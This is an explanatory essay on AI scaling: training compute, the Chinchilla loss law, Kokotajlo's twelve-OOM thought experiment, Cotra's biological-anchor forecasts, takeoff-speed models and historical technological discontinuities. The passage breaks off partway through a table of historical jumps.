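# Whether much larger AI training runs would bring new kinds of capability, and how far intuitions about limits can be trusted

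## The question and its terms

Scaling an AI model means training it with more computation, usually by making the model larger and giving it more data. The language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents descend from a series in which each generation used far more computation than the last. Researchers disagree about what a single training run would produce if it used a thousand, a million or a trillion times more computation than past runs, and whether the result would differ from earlier models in kind or only in degree. People have a mixed record of predicting what models will be able to do. Some declared tasks out of reach that a model performed soon afterwards, and others promised abilities that did not come on time. We therefore also need to ask how far intuitions about limits can be trusted.

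### Training runs and their compute

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During a training run, a program feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers call this first stage pretraining. Post-training then rewards the model for useful answers and for longer chains of reasoning.

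Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. To predict from one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as many operations. This adds up to about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute C for training a model with N parameters on D tokens is about 6 × N × D.

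*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives an estimate of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for the training run. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on what GPT-3 implied, gives a similar figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations every second for a day.

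Numbers of this size are easier to handle as orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Three more OOMs mean a thousand times more compute, six a million times, and twelve a trillion times. OpenAI has not published the compute used for GPT-2 (2019) or GPT-4 (2023), but outside estimates are near 2 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two OOMs below and two above GPT-3. The spacing was partly deliberate. OpenAI staff quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5* describe a convention that each whole GPT number meant a hundredfold increase.

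Raw compute has since grown more slowly than one might expect from the model names. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than one OOM above GPT-4. A run six OOMs above GPT-3 would take 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 15,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. A run twelve OOMs above GPT-3 would take 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP and can be considered only as a thought experiment.

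### Loss, perplexity and the Chinchilla law

Pretraining has its own score, called loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token. Given "I", the model gives "really" a probability of 10 percent. Given "I really", it gives "like" 50 percent, and given "I really like", it gives "chocolate" 2 percent. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithms come to 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91 after the sign change, so the loss is 2.30. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero.

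Perplexity expresses the same quantity in a more readable form, as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 10, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity. Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. The text must also be new to the models, because otherwise a good score may reflect memory. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe how OpenAI met these conditions by scoring 13 of its models on one fixed sample of its own internal code.

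A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of data. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at the company DeepMind, who trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team then built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

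L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the run is. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy, or unpredictability, of natural text. For example, several words could reasonably follow "I really like", and even a perfect model couldn't know which one a stranger chose. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as the number of parameters N grows. B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data, and it shrinks as the number of tokens D grows. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to their runs and found the constants A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28 and E = 1.69.

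With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, so there is a split between model size and data that minimises loss. At GPT-3's compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the 2022 constants put that split at about 24 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens. The size penalty is then 0.120 and the data penalty 0.146, which together make a reducible loss of 0.266. Adding the irreducible 1.69 gives a total loss of 1.956. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining reducible loss, which falls to 0.032 after six such increases and 0.004 after twelve.

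| Compute, optimally split | Loss (2022 fit) | Perplexity (2022 fit) | Loss (2024 re-fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP, as for GPT-3 | 1.956 | 7.07 | 1.994 |
| Six OOMs more | 1.722 | 5.60 | 1.832 |
| Twelve OOMs more | 1.694 | 5.44 | 1.818 |
| Without limit | 1.690 | 5.42 | 1.817 |

The last column uses constants from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. The team, from the research group Epoch AI, read 240 data points off a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had further distorted the published constants. Their fit raises E to 1.817 and the exponents to 0.348 and 0.366. The 2022 constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla with 20. The re-fit gives about 20, which resolves the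 inconsistency. That ratio has held up well as practical advice, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes its near constancy to α and β being almost equal.

The height of the floor is far less certain. The two values of E differ by 0.127, four times the gain that the 2022 version leaves after six more OOMs. Extrapolation adds to the uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger ones, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. DeepMind's own experiments at fixed budgets ended at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. The lower rows of the table therefore show only what the formula gives, assuming unlimited fresh text and energy.

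Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave the main question open. Predicted loss falls by less than 0.03 between the sixth and the twelfth added OOM, and we can't tell from the scaling law which abilities a model would gain over that range. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, such as a key step in a proof, and a better model raises its probability of getting that token right from 1 percent to 90 percent. Average loss would drop by only 0.0045, but the model could now do something valuable. The improvement might equally come from better prediction of surnames, misspellings and stylistic quirks, in which case a million times more compute would add very little of value.

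One of the OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* describes the same gap, saying that test loss is predictable but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss. His remark appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

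### Raw compute, effective compute and post-training

Chinchilla also showed that models trained with the same number of operations can perform differently. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent.

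Effective compute accounts for such improvements by multiplying raw compute by the gain in efficiency over some older method. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 before the Chinchilla results and made it very large for its data. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the 2022 formula predicts a loss of 2.00. A run that split its compute better between parameters and data would reach that loss with about a third as much compute, so knowing the better split was equivalent to almost tripling the hardware. With the 2024 constants, the benefit is smaller, a factor of about 1.6. Better network designs and cleaner data also raise effective compute.

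According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but many companies train a smaller model for much longer because it is cheaper to run.

Post-training is a separate source of progress that pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that the loss measures the raw pretrained model, which later learns to solve science problems and write code through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The effect can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, that had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

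Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated the general size of the effect in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Among models with the same pretraining perplexity, scores still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

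A more capable model may come from a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* explains that OpenAI, short of time, put its effort into post-training a smaller model. Anyone who credits recent gains to "scale" therefore has to specify what was scaled. A millionfold increase in raw compute requires a million times more arithmetic, while the same increase in effective compute could come partly from better methods. Post-training can also improve a model without any change to its pretraining.

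The three are still connected. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On that view, a much larger pretraining run would also leave more intelligence for post-training to harness, so a forecast based on pretraining alone would understate the result.

### Three meanings of "qualitatively new"

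People who argue about scale use "qualitatively new" to mean three different things. The first is a jump, where a test score rises far more steeply than its earlier trend. The second is a capability that is new in kind, one that earlier models did not show in any practical number of attempts. The third is a capability that nobody foresaw. Each can occur without the other two.

Suppose a smaller model solves a mathematics problem in 2 percent of attempts and a larger one solves it in 90 percent. The larger model's capability is not new in kind, because the smaller model, given 200 attempts and a way to check the answers, would have a 98 percent chance of finding the solution. A researcher who had counted the smaller model's rare successes could have anticipated the improvement.

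Capabilities that are new in kind can arrive without a jump or a surprise in scores. On an exam whose questions run from easy to extremely hard, each year's model might gain five points, exactly on trend, by solving questions that its predecessor would have missed in a million attempts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a similar experience with two models from the last weeks of 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. He found them only incrementally better than earlier models, but across an "invisible capability line" beyond which many much harder coding problems opened up. This is one user's impression, and older models might have solved the same problems with enough retries.

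A capability can also be unforeseen without being new or sudden. Suppose users discover that a model can often identify the author of an anonymous paragraph, which no one had thought to ask it to do. Researchers then test the older models and find that they all have the same skill, and that it has been improving steadily for years.

Real cases often combine the meanings. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. *The Scaling Hypothesis* regards this as qualitatively different from anything GPT-2 did, and says that standard language benchmarks showed no sign of the leap. If that is right, the ability was new in kind and largely unforeseen, and it came without a jump in the usual scores. Researchers often call such an ability emergent, meaning that smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and the smaller models' scores did not predict it.

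Each meaning needs different evidence. To show that a capability appeared in a jump, researchers need scores from a series of models. To show that it is new in kind, they need to test the older models on it many times. They can check a claim that nobody foresaw it only against predictions that people wrote down beforehand.

### The three positions

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that loss has fallen as compute has grown, roughly as the formulas describe. They disagree about what further compute would bring, and have taken three positions.

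- Compute is enough: with enough additional compute, methods much like the present ones would produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Gradual growth: larger runs will keep producing more capable models, but the gains will come in steps that people can largely foresee from the models before them.
- A ceiling: scaling will run into a limit, whether in data, energy, money or what a model can learn by prediction, before it produces anything so far-reaching.

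## The case that much more compute would be enough

People who think more compute would be enough start from the claim that a model can't become very good at predicting the next word without learning to reason. The writer Gwern makes this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. If it is right, developers can get a model to reason without first discovering how reasoning works. They only need to keep lowering its prediction error, which they know how to do with more compute.

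### Why better prediction might require reasoning

Gwern follows an imaginary model through training and gives its error in bits per character, which is loss measured per character in base-2 logarithms. The numbers are rough illustrations. The untrained model starts at 8 bits per character. Its error falls to about 5 as it learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes every few letters, and to between 3 and 4 as it learns to spell. Learning which words tend to occur together brings the error below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

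The remaining improvements in prediction are small on average and hard to make. A model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle", instead of guessing, gains less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of a character's death ten sentences earlier gains less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern estimates that human readers reach about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits lower than a model that writes passable sentences. Such a model has already learned the simple statistical patterns. To close the gap, it has to predict that ice cream in a freezer will freeze and not melt, or infer what a scheming dinner guest wants. On this argument, closing the gap requires most of what people call intelligence.

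The same reasoning explains why size should matter. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so a small model with little data will memorise. The internet contains far more sums than that, so in a large enough run, learning the procedure takes less space than memorising them. Gwern expects the same to happen with more general skills.

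Gwern's essay treats GPT-3's learning from examples in the prompt as a case of this. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text, yet it could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic after seeing a few examples. Web pages are full of small patterns that a reader has to pick up on the spot, such as a list that pairs countries with their capitals. There are too many to learn one by one, so a model predicts better if it learns to pick up patterns in general.

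Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, was less impressed by this ability. Someone who speaks English and French needs only two examples to see that the task is translation. GPT-3 had already been trained on both languages, so it only had to recognise the task, which is much easier than learning a new skill. A model that learned to play an unfamiliar video game after a few hours of practice would be better evidence, but Cotra had not seen anything like that by 2022.

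By this argument, a perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but Gwern also worried that training might never get close to one. It might require more text than exists, or the model might use up its capacity storing facts. GPT-3 eased these worries only up to its own size, where loss was still falling along the same curve as for smaller models. Gwern extended that curve, calling the exercise irresponsible, and estimated that matching human readers at predicting text would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The curve predates the Chinchilla law and has no term for irreducible loss, so the true figure could be far higher.

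### Five ways to spend 10³⁵ FLOP

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asked what people could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times more compute. The thought experiment supposes that all computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match, and asks how likely it is that transformative AI would appear by the end of 2020. Training runs that took 10²³ FLOP in reality, such as GPT-3's, could then use 10³⁵. With unlimited compute the answer would be trivial, because a program could search through every possible design, but with a limit of 10³⁵ FLOP people can give different probabilities. Kokotajlo described five projects that might succeed.

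**OmegaStar** would be a larger version of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar had about 10⁸ parameters. OmegaStar would have ten million times more, roughly the size of a human brain if one parameter counts as one synapse. Kokotajlo estimated that it would need at most 10³⁰ FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft, and about 10³⁴ to train for as long on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store. The rest of the budget would go to predicting the internet's text, images and video and to chatting with billions of people. The hope is that a model this large would learn skills that carry over from one game to another. Some people Kokotajlo consulted worried that larger models of this type might train worse.

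**Amp(GPT-7)** begins with a language model that has 10¹⁷ parameters and is trained on 10¹⁷ tokens of text, audio and video. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Users then write a library of prompts for small jobs, such as splitting a question into parts or searching the web. "Amp" is short for amplification, in which many calls to the model work together, each doing part of a task too long for any one call. A program sets up 50,000 groups of these calls, runs each group for 100 million calls, copies the best groups with variations, and repeats this for 50,000 generations.

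Kokotajlo estimated that this last stage would take 1.5 × 10³⁵ FLOP, but a commenter found two mistakes. Running a trained model takes two operations per parameter per token, not six, which lowers the estimate to 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. But he had also counted only one token per call. If a call takes 1,000 tokens, the estimate rises to 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP, and the project would have to shrink this stage more than a thousandfold to stay within the budget.

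Crystal Nights, named after a short story, would repeat evolution in a simulated world until intelligent creatures appeared, in case neural networks of any size lack some essential ingredient. Copying natural evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a million times too much, so the designers would need shortcuts. They could start with land animals that already have large brains, let big brains develop without needing extra food, and feed the creatures that solve puzzles. Breeders changed dogs much faster than nature changed wolves, but the idea that these shortcuts together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of a million is a guess.

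**Skunkworks** uses the compute for engineering. Its simulations use a million times more compute than today's, and a search program tries 1,000 variants of each design over 1,000 generations. On a small scale, this approach has worked for NASA's ST5 spacecraft, where an evolutionary search designed antennas. A pair of them reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a pair from a contractor. A commenter who works in aerospace replied that progress there often waits for experimental data that faster computers can't supply, such as how fuel sloshes in weightlessness. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, and had never been sure that Skunkworks would be transformative.

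**Neuromorph** simulates a brain. A detailed model of a firing nerve cell takes about 1.2 million FLOP per second, so a whole human brain would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 10²⁵ FLOP for a simulated year. Because nobody can scan a brain well enough to copy it, researchers would fill in the missing details at random, run the result for a year, and keep adjusting any version that showed signs of learning. The budget would cover 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each.

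Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, asked why nobody had already done this with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost about three dollars in 2021. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each of the 302 cells individually, which human genes can't do for billions of cells. He added that Neuromorph only has to produce something that works, not a faithful copy. Shah answered that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the simulation would cost only $300. He expected unforeseen details, such as how to connect the neurons, to use up any budget. Neither had studied the worm research, so they left the question open. Kokotajlo still thought Neuromorph the least likely of the five projects to succeed, though he put its chances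 above 50 percent.

### From 90 percent to 80

Kokotajlo put the probability of transformative AI in this scenario at 90 percent. His own reasoning gave 99 percent, and he lowered it out of caution. In a later comment he went down to 80 percent, for reasons that he listed with rough numbers:

- Scaling laws might break down. This would hurt OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) most, and it cost about 5 points because the other projects depend on them less.
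- Training might require long tasks, such as projects that last months, before a model learns to do anything transformative. Even 10³⁵ FLOP would then buy too little practice. This cost 10 points.
- There might be obstacles that nobody had thought of, which cost another 5.

These estimates are judgements, not measurements, and they depend on how independent the five projects are. Five independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success. But the projects all depend on the assumption that a large enough search or training run will find general intelligence if someone rewards the right behaviour. If that is wrong, several would fail together.

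In the discussion below the essay, one reviewer made a more basic complaint, that the examples describe what goes into each project and leave readers to imagine what comes out. In Skunkworks, engineers run bigger simulations, but the essay doesn't specify what they could then build. Nobody knows what one generation of Amp(GPT-7) achieves, so it is unclear what 50,000 would achieve. Researchers could have tried a smaller version with GPT-3, and the reviewer asked why they hadn't.

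Kokotajlo accepted that the essay could have argued more for its outcomes. He had hoped that critics would say why a particular design would fail. He had also held back because he didn't want to publish a persuasive recipe for dangerous AI, and he had chosen twelve OOMs over six partly for that reason. When another reader asked how the systems would change the world, he answered that OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) could plan, understand their own situation, and automate much of the economy and of AI research. The reader remained unsure, which seems fair because skill at 30,000 video games doesn't obviously transfer to running a laboratory.

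Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on the computing power of the brain, gave lower odds, 65 percent that twelve more OOMs would be enough and 25 percent that six would. Kokotajlo pointed out that these odds still reach 50 percent at about ten OOMs above GPT-3. When he entered that figure into a later forecasting model, the result was a 50 percent chance of drastic change by 2033. Someone can therefore strongly doubt the five projects and still expect transformative AI soon.

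### Biological anchors

Kokotajlo wrote the essay to settle a disagreement with a longer forecast, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The report was a project of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and took its starting points, or anchors, from biology. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra explained that AI would count as transformative if it made the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

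The main anchor is the human brain, and the calculation multiplies three quantities:

training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of its own working time. Cotra put it at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for cruder human designs. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴ if the model resembles existing networks. KP^α is the number of training examples such a model needs according to a scaling law, about 10¹³. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds the model must work before it gets feedback on its performance.

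Multiplying F by the number of examples gives 10²⁹ FLOP for each second of horizon. Predicting a word has a horizon of about one second. If the model has to practise on tasks that last a working day, or about 30,000 seconds, the total rises to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. For projects that last a year, it is 3 × 10³⁶. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She used a range of values for every quantity, and her median estimates ran from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones.

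Other anchors gave more extreme estimates. A human brain performs only about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years of life, while all the nervous systems in a billion years of animal evolution performed about 10⁴¹. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and combined them. Kokotajlo measured her chart with a ruler and found the median of the combined estimate near 10³⁵ FLOP, so her answer to his question was about 50 percent.

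That difference moves the forecast by a decade. Cotra combined the compute requirement with forecasts of computer prices, spending and better algorithms, and her median date for transformative AI was a little after 2050. If someone raised the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough from 50 to 80 percent, and multiplied the probability for every smaller amount of compute by the same factor of 1.6, the forecast would change as follows. Cotra's 30 percent chance of transformative AI by shortly after 2040 would become 48 percent, which would put the new median at about that time.

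*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) supports the same view with a shorter argument. It estimates that a model with between 2 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters could match anything a brain does in one second, and treats longer reasoning as a chain of these one-second steps. On these figures, training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP would have a reasonable chance of matching people on all skills except those that are hardest to train.

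Cotra moved towards Kokotajlo in her 2022 update. She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent and brought her median forward to 2040. She did so mainly because she now thought a model would only need to automate most of AI research, rather than do almost any remote job, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. Programming also suits short-horizon training, because a computer can check code quickly and there is plenty of code to learn from. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a language model of roughly brain size, trained much as GPT-3 was, would be enough.

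The Chinchilla law, by contrast, raised the compute requirement, because it implied that a model of a given size needs more data than Cotra had assumed, and she had taken the model's size from the brain. The result also exposed a weakness in her method. Commenters objected that a more efficient way to train models ought to bring transformative AI closer. Their objection is sound unless a model needs to be as large as a brain, which Cotra had assumed without showing it.

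The forecast's largest known error was in its estimate of algorithmic progress, not its assumptions about brains. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3. With growth in hardware and spending included, effective compute rose 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Rerunning a later version of the model with the newer figures put human-level AI in 2030.

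### The thought experiment in 2026

No training run has come near 10³⁵ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁶ is only about 2.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Yet current AI systems resemble parts of Amp(GPT-7). They browse the web, write and run programs, and split long jobs among several copies of a model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that models often complete very large programming jobs when a computer can check the result. It predicts further gains from better scaffolding, the software that organises calls to a model. Kokotajlo called this software a bureaucracy.

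His budget therefore looks far larger than these abilities required. That supports his side of the argument with Cotra, but it doesn't show that compute alone would have been enough, because the thought experiment froze methods at 2020 and real developers improved theirs. If training became three times more efficient every year for six years, the total gain would be about 700-fold, or nearly three OOMs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would then be equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, between five and six OOMs above GPT-3. By this rough conversion, the run covers a little less than half of the twelve OOMs and comes close to the point at which Carlsmith gave a 25 percent chance of transformative AI. The conversion also leaves out much of what post-training added.

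More compute could also lead to new methods. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, wrote in a comment on the essay that the best use of a trillion times more compute might be to search for better learning algorithms rather than to train bigger networks. If so, Kokotajlo's scenario would also produce new methods, and his five projects understate what it could achieve.

Crystal Nights and Neuromorph were meant as fallbacks in case ordinary neural networks stalled, and so far nobody has needed them. Transformative AI has not arrived, though, if the test is tenfold faster growth. Forecasters in this tradition now rely less on comparisons with the brain. The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) derives the required compute from the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company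 would rather keep than all of its human programmers, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### The argument from brains

Biology also gives a reason to expect new kinds of ability. As Gwern notes, human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains. They are about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and have the same general design, yet people do algebra, write laws and build spacecraft, and chimpanzees do nothing similar. If a threefold enlargement could produce those abilities, a millionfold enlargement of an artificial network might also produce abilities that nobody would expect from the smaller version.

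Gwern suggests that a small average improvement in text prediction, even the last fractions of a bit, could matter a lot for the same reason that a bigger brain does. Chimpanzees manage most everyday activities about as well as people do, with a brain that uses much less energy. A bigger brain helps with rare and unfamiliar decisions, and a single bad one can land a person in prison or kill them.

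One reply is that humans got their new abilities from culture. A commenter on Cotra's update estimated that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits through the senses in a lifetime, about as much as an animal with a similar brain and lifespan would. People also learn from about 10¹⁰ bits of language, selected from what earlier generations worked out and passed on. On this view, a human without culture would be a fairly ordinary primate, and better training data made the difference. Language models have had such data from the start, so a larger network can use it better but can't repeat the gain that came from first getting it.

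Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn algebra. Something about the human brain allows it to absorb what others know. Extra size may have carried our ancestors past the point where language and teaching became possible, and knowledge then built up over thousands of generations. If so, scale did produce something new in kind, by opening up a new source of learning. The comparison would then favour larger models only if they could also reach a new source. They might, for example, become able to do original research and learn from the results.

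Another reply is that evolution may have selected human and chimpanzee brains for different things. Chimpanzees never came under pressure to do science, or anything much like it. If our ancestors gained an advantage from talking, teaching and planning together, then selection pressures changed along with brain size, and we can't credit the result to size alone. By contrast, developers train small and large language models on the same task, so weak forms of an ability are more likely to appear early, and a sudden leap like the one between chimpanzees and humans is less likely.

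Evolution was also inefficient at producing intelligence, because it selected for survival and every extra neuron required food and added weight. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* points out that the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, far too few to set each of 10¹⁴ synapses. Developers can directly reward the abilities they want, so they might produce them with much less compute than evolution used.

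Brains show that a physical system can acquire human abilities with fairly little compute, but we can't infer from them how much today's training methods would need. If a brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in 32 years it uses about three times as much compute as GPT-3's training run and a hundredth as much as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If matching that total were enough, GPT-3 would have been close to an educated adult, and it clearly wasn't. Either people inherit a great deal from evolution or they learn far more from each operation than a language model does.

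## The case that capabilities grow gradually

In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, researchers get a trillion times more compute overnight. Real developers have increased compute by a factor of about a hundred at most from one generation of models to the next, so people could study each model before its successor arrived. Those who expect gradual growth think people will learn most of what is coming from these intermediate models, though they don't necessarily expect the changes to be small or slow.

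### Weaker versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first. For example, before a company has an AI that can complete a large software project alone, it or a competitor will probably have one that completes most of the project and needs help with the rest. Customers would pay for that weaker system, and it would already change how programmers work.

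Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports how Christiano turned this into a prediction about the economy. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent today. Christiano still gave about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff, in which the four-year doubling doesn't come first.

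The argument is weakest for technologies that have no useful weaker version. Half the critical mass of uranium, for example, produces no nuclear explosion. Some critics think self-improving AI would similarly have little effect until it could do research unaided, after which progress would be very rapid. Gradualists answer that AI will speed up research long before it can do all of the work, so progress will already be fast when people are no longer needed.

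### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can automate all of them. The starting point is already high, since AI at the 20 percent level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

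The model measures the distance between the two points in effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that training the more capable system would take four OOMs more than training the weaker one, but he thought anything from one to eight plausible. The speed depends on three quantities that multiply together:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

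A simple calculation that assumes no help from AI has effective compute growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. A more careful treatment of human investment lengthens this to 12 years. Davidson then lets AI take over part of the work of improving chips and algorithms, as well as other work in the economy, which shortens the time to five years. He also runs the model many times with different assumptions. The median is three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5.

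Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but the slope is still dangerously steep.

Davidson's model can't show that progress will be gradual, because it partly assumes gradual progress. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the model, explains that he estimated the compute needed for AI to do 20 percent and 100 percent of tasks, then interpolated between them. If most tasks became possible only near the end of that range, the transition would be much more abrupt. He also assumed that capabilities improve continuously with research effort, and left out the supply of training data.

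If four orders of magnitude separate a system that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks from one that can do them all, then the single enormous run in the thought experiment, six orders of magnitude larger than its predecessor, could cross the whole gap at once. The gradual view is therefore mostly a prediction that developers will scale up in smaller steps. If someone skipped the intermediate models, there would be no weaker versions to learn from.

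### Jumps in the history of technology

History gives some idea of how often technologies advance in small steps. The research group AI Impacts collected cases for its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). It looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. It then chose measures that each invention might have affected, such as the height of the tallest building, and gathered historical data on them.

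AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted a jump of more than ten years as a substantial discontinuity and one of at least 100 years as a large one. It called a jump robust if it judged that the jump clearly departed from the earlier trend.

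*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends. Of these, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 12 had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust discontinuities, and the paper describes each event and its likely causes.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Structure height | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of rapidly taller pyramids |
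| *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
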